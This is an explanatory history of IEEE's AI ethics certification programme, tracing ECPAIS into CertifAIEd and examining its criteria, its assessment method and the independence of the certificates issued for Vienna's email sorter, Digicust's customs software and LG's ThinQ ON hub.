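# IEEE's AI ethics certification, from ECPAIS to CertifAIEd

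## 2018 to 2020: why IEEE set out to certify AI ethics

IEEE CertifAIEd is a voluntary programme that certifies that AI systems meet a set of ethical criteria. It belongs to the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), the standards-writing arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society with about 421,000 members. IEEE SA started the programme in October 2018 as the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS) and renamed it CertifAIEd in 2021. "Autonomous and intelligent systems", or AIS, is IEEE's term for AI products, services and systems.

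### How certification works

Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product, organisation or person meets stated requirements. A standard lists the requirements, and a certificate is a statement that they have been met. Any company can buy and follow ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, but it receives a certificate only after an outside body has checked its practices and confirmed that they meet the standard.

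In a self-declaration, the supplier examines its own product, states that it conforms, and is responsible if the statement proves false. Suppliers of telecommunications equipment and motor vehicles often do this (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021, *AI Certification*). In third-party assessment, someone other than the supplier checks the product, as Underwriters Laboratories does for electrical safety. Under the European Union's CE mark rules, suppliers can self-declare low-risk products, but high-risk products need third-party assessment.

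In a third-party scheme, the scheme owner writes the criteria and controls the mark. An applicant submits a system, an assessor examines it against the criteria, and a certifier reviews the assessment and issues or refuses the certificate. One body can hold several of these roles, but the scheme then loses some credibility. An applicant who is also the certifier has a clear conflict of interest. A less obvious conflict arises when the same organisation sets the criteria, reviews the applications and depends on the fees for income. Cihon and colleagues anticipated this problem in a Danish label for IT security and data ethics.

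### From the Global Initiative to ECPAIS

In 2018 IEEE SA had more than 1,250 active standards, most of them concerned with interoperability, safety and trade. It had moved into ethics in April 2016, when, according to the OECD, IEEE launched its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. Konstantinos Karachalios, then managing director of IEEE SA, recalled that some engineers resisted, objecting that ethics was a matter for politicians. He was interviewed for *Establishing AI Ethics*, an article by the AI research and media company Emerj. The initiative's main product was *Ethically Aligned Design*, a book of more than 100 recommendations by over 600 experts. IEEE SA also opened the P7000 series, a set of projects to write standards on ethical questions in technology. The P stands for "project" and marks a standard still in preparation.

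Recommendations and unfinished standards gave a company nothing to show its customers. Meeri Haataja, the first chair of ECPAIS, argued that organisations had few credible ways to communicate that their AI was trustworthy. In *How certification promotes responsible innovation in the algorithmic age*, Haataja also credits *Ethically Aligned Design* with inspiring the programme. The first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* appeared in March 2019, five months after ECPAIS began, so earlier drafts presumably inspired it.

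At the launch, IEEE said ECPAIS would define a certification process and a series of marks, beginning with transparency, accountability and the reduction of algorithmic bias (systematic skew in a system's results). It named eight founding members: the companies Saidot, Accenture, Combient, Vega Systems and VERSES, the cities of Vienna and Espoo, and Finland's Ministry of Finance. A copy of the announcement in ITOps Times adds a ninth, H5. Two of the programme's leaders held posts at member companies. Haataja was chief executive of Saidot, and Ali Hessami, the vice-chair who designed the method, was a director of Vega Systems.

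IEEE SA made its boldest promise on its website. It wrote that smart homes, companion robots and autonomous vehicles needed to show consumers at a glance whether a recognised body of experts deemed them "safe" or "trusted", through "a publicly available and transparent series of marks". Smith quoted the passage in *IEEE Program Tackles Challenges of Ethics in Automation* in launch week, so it was part of the plan from the start. The promise went well beyond the three chosen topics, since a vehicle can be transparent, accountable and free of bias and still be unsafe because its brakes are bad. IEEE also hadn't settled what it would certify. In the launch announcement it referred to certified products, systems and services, but on the website it referred to certifying "the processes around" them.

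IEEE SA also did not intend to issue the certificates itself. Hessami told Emerj that ECPAIS was not a certification body and that self-certification by AI businesses "could be a risk". Karachalios expected outside organisations to verify systems using IEEE's processes, which would make IEEE SA the "scheme owner" in conformity assessment terms.

### Three criteria sets and a promised mark

In the first year, IEEE SA's experts wrote three sets of criteria, which they finished in December 2019. IEEE announced the end of Phase I on 26 February 2020. According to Haataja, the accountability set covers matters such as how an organisation tracks what its systems do and how people oversee and control them. The transparency set includes whether the public know they are dealing with an AI system and whether its purpose and operation are clear. The bias set is for judging whether a system's bias is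 acceptable, on the assumption that some bias will remain.

Outsiders could not judge the criteria because IEEE shared them only with participants in Phase II. Taking part in ECPAIS required corporate membership of IEEE SA, although the launch announcement had called the programme open to all interested entities. In 2022, IEEE published a specification for the transparency criteria, with an overview and examples (IEEE, 2022).

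For Phase II, IEEE invited companies and governments to run proofs of concept, try the criteria in particular industries and help work out how to apply them. It also promised a service for autumn 2020 that would combine consultation with a quality mark. Combining the two is awkward because an adviser has an interest in seeing the applicant pass.

There is little sign that the mark arrived on time. Cihon and colleagues still described ECPAIS as under development in May 2021, and the first certificate, for software used by the City of Vienna, dates from that year. More than 50 people from banks, law firms and other organisations in Canada, the United States and Britain helped write a finance playbook in which IEEE hoped to speed the adoption of ECPAIS certifications. The OECD's catalogue entry, *IEEE Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS)*, repeats the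 promise of "safe" or "trusted" marks almost word for word, but lists no use cases and carries a disclaimer that the OECD does not vet the tools. Neither the playbook nor the catalogue entry is evidence that anybody had used the criteria to certify a system.

### The AuroraAI pilot

Karachalios told Emerj that ECPAIS already had the government of Finland and the cities of Vienna and New York as its first customers, which he described as "more like partners". The Finnish project was AuroraAI, a Ministry of Finance programme to build a network that would steer citizens towards suitable services at turning points in their lives, such as moving away to study. Emerj described it as a joint pilot by the government and ECPAIS. Karachalios, relaying Saidot's account, described a future in which every algorithmic system would have an identity, a description and a certificate.

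The Finnish documents describe something much more modest. Haataja led the ethics work in AuroraAI's preliminary study, which ran from September 2018 to February 2019. The resulting recommendations, *Etiikka-työkokonaisuuden suositukset* (Haataja and Latvanen, 2019), proposed an eight-point ethical code, a group to monitor compliance with it, and ethical impact assessments. On certifying the system itself, they only advised Finland to keep working to link AuroraAI to international standards and certification. They could hardly have gone further, because ECPAIS did not finish its criteria until ten months after the study closed.

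No certificate seems to have followed. *Governing Ethical AI Transformation* (Leikas, Johri and colleagues, 2022) discusses AuroraAI's ethics work at length but never mentions ECPAIS, though its co-authors included Latvanen and someone who worked at the Ministry of Finance. It concentrates on an ethics board set up in autumn 2020, when the programme's aims and technical plans were mostly settled, and acknowledges "openly expressed suspicions of ethics washing", meaning talk about ethics that does little more than improve a reputation.

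AuroraAI achieved very little. At a panel in November 2023, the ministry put the cost of the technology at 10 million euros, according to *What we learned from AuroraAI* (2023), a post from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence. By then the network survived as an add-on to a wellbeing questionnaire for young people. The AI recommended outreach youth work whatever answers they gave, and the system was due to go offline at the end of the year. Nobody appears to have applied the ECPAIS criteria to AuroraAI, so the pilot is not evidence for or against them.

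### Criteria for contact-tracing apps

The COVID-19 pandemic gave ECPAIS a more concrete task. In 2020 governments were releasing phone apps to warn people who had been near an infected person, and many citizens distrusted the apps. A six-member ECPAIS panel wrote criteria for their transparency, accountability and privacy. A first version came out in July with a call for comments, and IEEE Standards Association's *Pandemics & Ethics* (2020) publicised the call. A fuller version followed on 14 October.

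David, Goldenstein and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE Use Case*, explain how the panel worked. Its members drew a diagram with the aim at the top and, below it, the factors that help achieve it ("drivers") and those that hinder it ("inhibitors"). They settled on seven drivers, such as fair and accessible control, and five inhibitors, such as misuse of the system. They split each into about eight smaller factors, derived requirements from those, and assigned every requirement to a responsible party, such as the developer or the operator. Some requirements are mandatory for certification, and others are only recommended.

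An assessment starts by rating an app's risks, which determine how many requirements it must meet. A low-impact app must meet some of them. A medium-impact app must meet more and also comply with the law and professional codes. An app likely to harm people's health, safety or rights must meet all the requirements. CertifAIEd later kept the drivers and inhibitors and the initial risk rating.

This time IEEE SA published the full requirements, which run to more than 100 pages, in a free document. Its cover is marked "draft", although the panel wrote that it assumed this was the final deliverable. IEEE SA did not certify any apps, however. David and colleagues wrote that case studies "may be initiated", and Hessami still described them as an intention in a later post for IEEE.

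The criteria also have a narrow scope. The panel defined an ethical app as one that enough people in a given place would find reasonable and proportionate, and it explicitly declined to judge whether contact-tracing apps work. An app could therefore meet every criterion without slowing an epidemic. Low uptake made this a real possibility. Hessami wrote that typically less than 20 per cent of the target population had used the apps, when 60 per cent or more might be needed.

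### What a certificate can and cannot do

The argument for certifying AI begins with the qualities of a system that buyers cannot see. Cihon and colleagues, who published in an IEEE journal but did not work for IEEE, divide these qualities into two kinds. Outsiders can detect "credence attributes", such as bias, only by observing a system many times or at great expense. Detecting "Potemkin attributes", such as how thoroughly a developer tested a system before release, requires inside information. A certifier can collect the evidence once for everybody. If customers then prefer certified products, developers have a reason to improve.

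Older schemes offer some support for this. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which found that certified companies were more likely to have real environmental practices and that companies with those practices performed better. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more eager to apply.

Certification can fail in two ways. In "symbol-substance decoupling", a certificate holder does not meet the criteria, or a system that does meet them is not certified. In "means-ends decoupling", the holder meets every criterion but the problem persists because the criteria were too simple or too rigid, or ignored local conditions. AI certification is exposed to both. In 2021, methods for verifying fairness, transparency and safety were still immature, and Cihon and colleagues are unsure how accurate third-party certification of AI systems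 would be. They rate its accuracy as medium in their text but high in their summary table.

They objected that developers would follow ECPAIS's recommendations "in a checklist fashion", that nobody had decided whether an auditor would verify applications, and that the programme prescribed the same things to AI developers worldwide. That last criticism seems a little harsh, because the contact-tracing criteria had three levels and allowed for local tailoring.

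Later research on how people respond to the labels had mixed results. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), based on 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people, found that labels raised trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. The three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) also found that a simple label raised trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found no general effect; trust rose only among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Its participants wanted independent verification more than anything else, but verification seals were the kind they understood least.

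A label can persuade people without being accurate. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Higher ratings on a traffic-light label raised their trust and the price they thought the product was worth. A mistaken certificate would presumably raise trust just as much. Pfeuffer also notes that pass-or-fail marks have a weakness, because a product without one may have failed or its maker may never have applied. Her participants treated unlabelled products as middling. *Beyond Black Boxes* found instead that people who had seen labelled systems trusted unlabelled ones less, so a mark could also hurt developers who have done nothing wrong but haven't applied.

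### Four tests of an informative certificate

This literature suggests four tests for ECPAIS and its successor. One is that the criteria should be clear, suited to the system's use and open to outsiders, since readers need to see the requirements to know what a pass means. At the end of 2020, only the contact-tracing criteria met this test.

The assessor should be qualified, independent of the applicant and, as Cihon and colleagues stress, able to gather evidence without relying on the applicant's documents. An outside firm that only reads what the applicant sends it does not meet the last requirement.

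The certifier should publish its results, including at least which version of which system the assessor examined, when, and against which criteria. Ideally it would also publish refusals, which would remove the ambiguity Pfeuffer raises about missing labels.

Finally, failure should have consequences. Cihon and colleagues argue that applicants make real changes when a failed assessment damages their reputation or sales, and that certifiers should keep checking after the initial assessment. This is the hardest requirement for a voluntary scheme to meet, because a developer who expects to fail can choose not to apply, and one who fails in private loses little more than the fee.

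## 2021: the CertifAIEd method and the first certificate, in Vienna

ECPAIS became CertifAIEd between October 2020 and November 2021. IEEE was still advertising a webinar on its ECPAIS page in October 2020, but it used only the new name when it announced the first certificate thirteen months later. It does not seem to have announced the change.

People close to the programme describe the change differently. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the first organisation to apply, wrote in a post for IEEE SA that CertifAIEd was a certification process "based on the work of" ECPAIS. Hessami (2024) treats them as one programme in the slides *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification*, using both names and still offering trainees a certificate as an "ECPAIS Accredited Assessor". Wiener Stadtwerke, the first certificate holder, also uses the old name in *Simply digital*,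 its account of 2021, as does IEEE UK and Ireland in *Recent Advances in the Assessment and Certification of AI Ethics* (2023), a lecture notice. Readers can safely take both names to mean the same scheme in documents from these years.

The main substantive change was the addition of a fourth set of criteria, for privacy, to the three IEEE had promised at the launch. Privacy entered through the 2020 contact-tracing criteria, and by November 2021 it had its own general set. In 2024 Hessami listed a fifth set, for responsible governance, but in 2026 IEEE still described the product certificate as covering four.

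IEEE had also more or less settled what it was certifying. In 2018 it had wavered between products and the processes around them, but the 2021 mark was for a "product, service, or system". Many of the criteria, however, concern the organisation behind it.

### The four criteria sets

In 2022 IEEE published a free "ontological specification" for each set that defines its terms and lists the main requirements. Groups of volunteer experts had worked these out using the same drivers and inhibitors as the contact-tracing panel.

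IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* (2022) defines accountability as taking responsibility for actions, omissions and outcomes and for their ethical consequences. The five drivers of accountability include human oversight and the user's ability to challenge a decision. The three inhibitors are errors, missing records and "rubber stamping", by which IEEE means doing the minimum needed to look ethical. The criteria assign responsibility only to people and organisations, because IEEE considers it premature to assign any to the AI system.

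IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* (2022) defines transparency less helpfully, as a set of values and the satisfaction of "a framework of expectations", which IEEE explains as autonomy, self-determination, and people's chosen communities and intimacies. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Privacy* (2022) uses the same definition for privacy. The definition suits privacy well enough but hardly explains transparency.

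The drivers and inhibitors are clearer. For transparency, users should be able to opt out and to rely on the system behaving predictably, while fear of liability and the protection of trade secrets are inhibitors. The privacy criteria go beyond data protection law to cover the private life and public identity of a person or group. They apply from a system's design to its retirement, and their inhibitors include accidental leaks, malicious breaches and government pressure for access.

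IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022) defines bias as recommendations or predictions that disproportionately favour one party over another. IEEE accepts that developers may add some bias deliberately to make outcomes fairer. The set therefore covers whether the organisation has put limits on harmful bias and can justify any use of protected characteristics. It also bars organisations from citing intellectual property to block an investigation into bias.

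Each requirement has a list of suitable evidence and is scored from 1 to 5. A 3 is normally a pass, though riskier matters may need a higher score. Most of the evidence is paperwork. For example, to show that it is not rubber-stamping, an organisation can submit organisation charts, annual reports, an ethics register, board minutes, and questionnaires from business partners and other third parties. Only the questionnaires come from outside the organisation, so a company that mainly wanted to look ethical could assemble most of this evidence.

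IEEE published only the top level of each set. The accountability and privacy sets have one more level below that, and the transparency and bias sets have two more. IEEE also states in capital letters that each specification is not an IEEE standard, because it did not go through the consensus process that a standard requires.

### Whether the criteria came from IEEE 7000

TÜV SÜD, a German testing company that later issued CertifAIEd certificates, wrote that the criteria "were derived from the IEEE 7000-2021", a standard that sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. The statement appears in Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024).

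The dates rule this out for three of the four sets. IEEE's experts finished the transparency, accountability and bias criteria in December 2019, but IEEE published the standard in 2021, as Plattform Industrie 4.0 Österreich (2022) confirms in a summary of talks. Trials had begun by September 2019, the date of two draft reports of ECPAIS trials that IEEE lists among the sources for its bias specification. One report covers sorting customer emails, and the other covers a tool for detecting sentiment in text.

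The privacy criteria came later, so the dates alone do not rule out a link to IEEE 7000. But IEEE does not list that standard as a source for any set of criteria, and it calls them all "independently developed". It had no general policy of leaving out standards, since the bias bibliography includes ISO 9001 and several others.

ECPAIS and the standard may still have a looser connection. The P7000 projects were already under way when ECPAIS began, and ideas may have passed between the groups while the standard was a draft. At the launch, Smith reported that ECPAIS "complements" the P7000 standards, which still seems the best description. TÜV SÜD's version matters because it gives the criteria the authority of a consensus standard, an authority IEEE itself disclaims.

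### The four phases of an assessment

IEEE SA divides the work into four phases in a leaflet for applicants, and its current web page, *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification*, has the same four.

| Phase | Who does what | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | The assessor and the applicant choose the system, describe how it operates, and discuss time, budget and staff | An agreed scope |
| Ethics profiling | The assessor and the applicant agree which values the system affects and how strongly | An Ethical Risk and Reward Profile, which determines the criteria |
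| Assessment | The assessor supplies the criteria and comments on the evidence; the applicant collects it | A Case for Ethics, written by the applicant |
| Certification and mark | A separate certifier reviews the Case for Ethics and related material | An Assessment Report, then the certificate, the mark and an entry in a public registry |

Ethics profiling determines which of the four sets apply and, through three impact levels like those for contact-tracing apps, how many of their requirements the applicant must meet. Both parties have to agree on the profile, so the applicant has some say in how hard its own examination will be. IEEE SA does not explain whether the certifier may reopen and correct a profile that was too lenient.

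The Case for Ethics is the applicant's argument that its system meets the criteria, with evidence for each. The assessor explains what the criteria require and comments on the evidence before the applicant submits the final document. This probably improves the systems, because applicants can fix weaknesses during the assessment. It also makes a pass less informative, since an applicant who keeps going can expect to succeed eventually. The leaflet does not describe what happens when a system fails the assessment.

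### The Vienna email sorter

The first applicant was Wiener Stadtwerke, a company owned by the City of Vienna. It has over 15,000 employees and provides more than two million customers with services including public transport, energy, parking and cemeteries. It sought certification for a single program, which sorts emails sent to the customer service department of its energy subsidiary, Wien Energie.

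Schabus explained the program in his post for IEEE SA. The department received more than 1,000 emails a day, and somebody had to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories so that it reached the right team. At 30 seconds each, sorting 1,000 emails takes one person roughly a working day. In 2019 the group began developing software to do the sorting. It could train the software on several hundred thousand emails that staff had already categorised. An employee still reads every email, decides what to do about it and writes the reply.

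Wiener Stadtwerke first described the system, including its data, design and effects on staff, to a panel of five IEEE experts. The panel then rated how likely the sorter was to undermine each of 26 ethical values, such as dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination. It concluded that the overall risk was low and that accountability was the most relevant of the four sets. Because the panel rated the risk low, only part of that set applied.

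That left 43 criteria. Some were technical, such as error analysis and tuning the settings that control how a model learns. Others concerned the organisation, such as human authority and the avoidance of "inaction, delay and indifference". Wiener Stadtwerke answered with software documentation, screenshots, meeting minutes, strategy papers and organisation charts. The Case for Ethics ran to 150 pages. Schabus and Clara Neppel of IEEE later presented the case at an Austrian government event, and remarked in their slides, included in BMF's *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2022), that this step took quite some work.

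The panel explained how far the applicant had met each of the 43 criteria and suggested improvements. IEEE SA then confirmed that the case justified certification.

This differs from the four phases in that IEEE SA did the whole job itself for the first certificate. It supplied the criteria, its experts rated the risk and judged the evidence, and it approved the result. Neither Schabus's post nor the slides mention a separate certifier, and there may not have been one yet, as this was a pilot. In 2018, IEEE SA had planned to leave certification to others.

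The sorter may already have been used in one of the programme's trials. One of the two trials in September 2019 concerned the "Categorization of Customer e-mails". IEEE does not name the applicant, but the task is the same, Wiener Stadtwerke started its project that year, and Schabus praised the results of the first phase in early 2020. If it was the same software, IEEE had developed its criteria partly by using the system that it later certified. That would be a sensible way to run a pilot, but it would make the later certification a weaker test of the method.

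### What the certificate covers

IEEE's announcement implied a much broader assessment than the one it had carried out. IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) calls Vienna the first city in the world "to certify responsible and sustainable AI Ethics implementation". It never mentions the email sorter, and comes closest when it quotes Deputy Director General Peter Weinelt referring to "our program". A reader would reasonably conclude that IEEE had examined how the city uses AI, when it had examined one program in one department of a subsidiary of a company that the city owns. Wiener Stadtwerke was more accurate in its own report, which says that its program for handling customer requests was certified.

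The announcement is also misleading about what was assessed, because IEEE SA described all four criteria sets without mentioning that the panel had applied only one. Weinelt said the company had sought certification because data security and data protection had to come first. Yet the panel did not apply the privacy set, even though the software processes customers' letters and learned from hundreds of thousands of them. Wiener Stadtwerke's report is misleading in the same way, since it states that the purpose of ECPAIS is to ensure "transparency, privacy and more".

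Leaving out the other three sets may well have been reasonable, because somebody reads every email anyway and a mistake usually just delays the answer. But delays can be unfair. If the software misdirected emails in imperfect German more often than others, their writers would wait longer, which is a matter for the bias criteria. The panel considered discrimination when it rated the 26 values, and presumably thought it unlikely. It did not require evidence under the bias set.

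In the accountability specification, IEEE also warns that certification becomes "progressively less effective" unless somebody updates it as technology, law and expectations change. The announcement gives neither an expiry date nor a software version, so readers cannot tell from it whether the certificate applies to the program Wien Energie uses today.

### How strict the assessment was

In Schabus's account, all the evidence came from Wiener Stadtwerke. He does not mention the panel running the software on emails it chose, interviewing customers or visiting the department. The experts may have asked searching questions, but by his account they relied on the applicant's description and documents, the weakness Cihon and colleagues warned about.

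The City of Vienna was already involved with IEEE as a founding member of ECPAIS. In a February 2020 IEEE announcement on Business Wire, Schabus called the results of the first phase "very promising" and the work fundamental to the city's strategy. IEEE wanted a first success, and the applicant had already backed the programme in public, though neither fact means that the panel judged the sorter leniently.

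A decent reply to these criticisms is that the effort of an assessment should be proportionate to the system's risks and rewards, as Neppel's slides for the BMF event state. That is surely right, and 150 pages is already a lot for a program that sorts emails. But an easy case reveals little about how the method would handle a hard one, such as software that screens job applicants.

The feedback on every criterion is better evidence that the experts scrutinized the system. A panel that only wanted to approve it would not have needed to comment 43 times or suggest improvements. Schabus wrote that the comments contained many useful suggestions, which implies that the experts found weaknesses, but none serious enough to prevent a pass.

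In the post for IEEE SA, Schabus called the framework practical for applicants and judged its scrutiny sufficient to protect the people affected and society at large. He had been through the process, so he is a good witness to its practicality. His view that it protects the public is weaker evidence, because his employer had just passed the examination and he was writing on the examiner's website.

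The assessment report would have settled much of this, but it does not seem to have been published. The 2022 slides direct readers to Schabus's post, as did IEEE's programme page in 2024. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* repeats the post's account and adds no independent check.

The specifications came out the year after the award, and IEEE labels every accountability requirement in the public version "high impact". The 43 criteria for a low-risk system therefore probably came from the unpublished level below. Schabus names six of these criteria, and none matches a heading in the public document.

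A reader who was considering the framework commented under his post, asking to see the whole report, or at least the 26 values and the 43 criteria, but no answer appears there.

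## 2022 to 2025: outside assessors, company products and the question of independence

IEEE SA examined the Vienna email sorter itself, but it had never meant to do all the work alone. Over the next four years it trained outside assessors, found partner organisations and extended the programme to private companies' products. Outside help let the programme assess more systems, but it also became important to know who an assessor works for, especially in 2025, when one LG company assessed another's product.

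### Training and authorising assessors

Would-be assessors must first take a course, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Assessor Training*. *Authorized CertifAIEd™ Assessor*, an IEEE SA flyer, gives the course length as two weeks, including private study and exercises on real cases. People who pass the final exam can apply for authorisation. A *Certificate of Completion* shows that the holder took the course but states that this does not imply authorised status. A *Certificate of Recognition* authorises the holder to profile and assess systems for two years.

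By 21 November 2024, 167 people in 28 countries had become authorised assessors, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0* (2024). But the programme apparently had only two publicly named certificates at the time.

Two weeks is a short time to learn to judge data protection, statistical bias and a company's management, although many trainees presumably already know one of these fields. IEEE SA has since added a practical course built around a mock assessment, which it advertises in *Ready to lead an AI ethics assessment?*

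According to IEEE SA's flyer, authorised assessors can also advise organisations on meeting the criteria and review other people's assessments for a certifier. An assessor who advised a company and then assessed it would be assessing the results of their own advice. IEEE SA describes the advice as "independent of" a CertifAIEd assessment, which may mean that nobody should do both jobs for the same client, or only that a client can buy advice without being assessed. The flyer contains no rule about assessors who belong to the same corporate group as the applicant.

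IEEE SA also recruited organisations, including TÜV SÜD, which announced a partnership covering standards, training and certification (TÜV SÜD, 2023). TÜV SÜD was already selling a guided risk assessment, a check of how far a company meets the rules, and courses on AI quality. The same firm could therefore train a company's staff, help the company prepare for certification and later certify its product. That need not compromise the certificate, but people reading it should be able to find out which of these services the holder bought.

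### Digicust's customs software

TÜV SÜD issued its first CertifAIEd certificate to Digicust, an Austrian start-up whose software automates customs clearance for manufacturers and logistics companies. The process took about a year and ended in summer 2024. TÜV SÜD announced the result on 10 October in the release that Euro Security carried.

The release is vague about what Digicust's AI does. Software that decides which goods need inspection carries much more risk than software that copies figures from an invoice into a customs form, and TÜV SÜD doesn't say which kind Digicust's is closer to. TÜV SÜD also doesn't name the certified product or version.

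TÜV SÜD is nearly as vague about the criteria, writing that the assessment "considers criteria such as" accountability, privacy, algorithmic bias and transparency. Those are all four sets of criteria, but the wording doesn't make clear whether Digicust had to meet all of them. This matters because IEEE SA had applied only part of one set in Vienna.

Philipp Coution, TÜV SÜD's head of AI quality, carried out the audit, and TÜV SÜD issued the certificate. Under IEEE SA's method, a separate certifier reviews the assessment. TÜV SÜD may have used different people for the two jobs, but it names only Coution. TÜV SÜD was at least a separate company from the applicant, Digicust, and there is no sign that it had any interest in Digicust beyond its fee. This makes Digicust's certificate stronger on independence than the one LG later received.

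No assessment report, scores or impact level appear to be public. Statements about the certificate also go beyond what the criteria cover. In a TÜV SÜD release that Digicust also posted on its website, Digicust co-founder Ahmad Haj Mosa said certification ensured the company's AI was "in line with the applicable safety standards". TÜV SÜD gave the need to keep unsafe goods out as one reason for paying attention to ethics. None of the four sets of criteria measures how well customs software catches unsafe goods.

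### LG's home hub

The Korean laboratory LG AI Research signed a contract with IEEE SA in mid-April 2024 and announced it on 23 September, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Selected as Ethics Certification Partner*. The laboratory had become an authorised assessor, but IEEE SA would still decide whether to certify. The newspaper overstated the laboratory's powers by calling it Korea's first "evaluation and certification body" for AI ethics.

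In its announcement, LG AI Research said it planned to prioritise the AI products and services of LG affiliates and global partners. Alpesh Shah, IEEE SA's managing director, praised LG's commitment to applying the programme "across its product lines". IEEE SA therefore knew from the start that one part of LG was likely to assess another's products.

The first of these products was the ThinQ ON, a home hub made by LG Electronics. It connects household appliances and lets users control them by talking to a generative AI system. If a user says they want to read, it can dim the lights, play quiet music and adjust the air conditioning. It also learns the household's habits. Because it is always on in the living room, it raises more serious privacy questions than an email sorter.

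The hub received its certificate in September 2025. LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) describes the procedure. The parties first agreed on the scope and signed a contract. LG AI Research then carried out the detailed assessment against all four criteria sets. Finally, IEEE SA conducted what LG AI Research calls a three-stage independent verification and awarded the mark.

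LG AI Research also published a short account of the results:

| Criteria set | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Accountability | An AI ethics secretariat is in operation; LG's "Responsible AI Policy" is mandatory; an ethics process covers planning and development |
| Privacy | LG's own security system, LG Shield, protects the data; LG carried out a personal information impact assessment |
| Transparency | The user manual explains what the hub can and cannot do; LG has defences against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make an AI system fail) |
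| Algorithmic bias | LG optimised the hub for Korean and applied algorithms to prevent bias; it has plans for regional differences as sales expand abroad |

This is more than TÜV SÜD published about Digicust, but it consists almost entirely of policies and features. LG AI Research gives no figures on whether the hub understands children, older people and speakers of regional dialects as well as it understands other users, which is the obvious bias question for a device that people talk to. It also omits the scores, the impact level, the software version and any expiry date. The reference to Korean suggests that the assessment concerned the Korean version, so buyers elsewhere have reason to be cautious about relying on it.

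LG AI Research nevertheless wrote that, with the certificate, risks such as wrong or biased answers "are blocked in advance" and that the hub's safety exceeds international standards. The published results support neither claim. CertifAIEd has no set of criteria for safety, and a mandatory policy does not stop a generative AI system from making mistakes.

### How independent the LG assessment was

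IEEE SA was less explicit than LG about who did what. In *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities*, it wrote that its collaboration with LG AI Research "supported" the certification. LG AI Research, by its own account, did the whole detailed assessment.

LG AI Research and LG Electronics are separate organisations, so this was not quite a self-declaration, but they share a brand and a parent group, and both stood to gain from a pass. In the usual method, the assessor and the applicant agree on the product's risk profile. If they followed that method, both parties to the agreement were LG organisations.

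LG AI Research may also have been assessing some of its own work. Its ethics office runs a quarterly working group in which the main LG companies compare their practices and look for joint solutions. One of the accountability results is operating an AI ethics secretariat. In the Korean edition, *2025 LG AI 윤리 책무성 보고서* (2026), that secretariat has the same name as LG AI Research's ethics office. LG Electronics may have its own office with that name, but if it doesn't, LG AI Research counted its own ethics office as evidence in the applicant's favour.

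It is also unclear whose AI model the hub uses. LG AI Research develops EXAONE, LG's family of AI models, but in its account of the certification it mentions only "high-performance generative AI" without naming the hub's model. The Korean edition also calls the certificate the product of "synergy" between LG AI Research's assessment skills and LG Electronics' product development, which is an odd thing for an assessor to say about the company whose product it assessed.

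IEEE SA says the result was "verified through" its own independent, multi-stage review. This is a real safeguard, because LG AI Research could not award the mark and somebody outside LG had to approve its work. Its strength depends on what the reviewers did, but neither organisation explains the three stages, identifies the reviewers or mentions whether they tried the hub themselves or changed any findings. If they only read the file, they would have depended on LG for the facts and struggled to notice anything LG had left out.

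IEEE SA also had some interest in the outcome. LG AI Research was its partner, and IEEE SA used the certificate in the same post to encourage other companies to apply. It presented LG as an example of "combining internal governance with external verification". That seems a fair description of the process, which was weaker than an assessment by an outsider.

A sister company can probably get documents and engineers' time more easily than an outside firm could, and an in-house assessor may find problems while they are still cheap to fix. These are good reasons for LG AI Research to review LG's products before they go to an assessor, but weaker reasons for it to be the assessor.

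IEEE SA probably had alternatives. TÜV SÜD had already certified a product, and IEEE SA's undated public list of assessors, in *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™*, includes about 20 people in South Korea, although some may work for LG. The list gives each assessor's country and level but no employer, so the public cannot use it to check for conflicts of interest. For example, it lists Philippe Coution, presumably the man who audited Digicust, in Singapore and does not mention TÜV SÜD.

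The problem is likely to recur, since LG AI Research plans to extend its ethics verification to other AI products across the group.

### Whether the ThinQ ON was the first certified product

IEEE SA calls the ThinQ ON the world's first AI product to receive CertifAIEd certification. This claim is hard to reconcile with the two earlier certificates, especially since IEEE SA's mark is for a "product, service, or system".

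LG AI Research's explanation is that IEEE had until then certified mainly government institutions, such as Vienna's public services, and that the ThinQ ON was the first product of a private company to pass. This may account for Vienna, where the applicant belonged to the city and used the software internally, but it does not account for Digicust, a private company that sells its software and received its certificate about a year before LG.

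In Korean, LG AI Research makes a slightly narrower claim, that the hub's certificate is the first in Korea and the world's first "in the AI product category". This could be true if "product" means a physical device rather than software or a service, but neither LG nor IEEE SA defines the category that way. The Korean edition also repeats the claim about private companies. The ThinQ ON is most safely described as the first consumer device known to have the certificate.

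There appears to be no complete public register of certified systems. IEEE SA's product page mentions a Product Certification Registry but lists no products. The Vienna email sorter, Digicust's software and the ThinQ ON appear to be the only publicly named certified systems.

### Joint Specification V1.0: grades instead of a single mark

While LG and TÜV SÜD were working with the existing method, IEEE SA was helping to design a different one. On 21 November 2024 it announced Joint Specification V1.0 with three partners: Positive AI, a French association; IRT SystemX, a French research institute; and VDE, the German electrical engineering association. They combined CertifAIEd with Positive AI's framework and VDE SPEC 90012, in which VDE breaks trustworthiness down into criteria and indicators.

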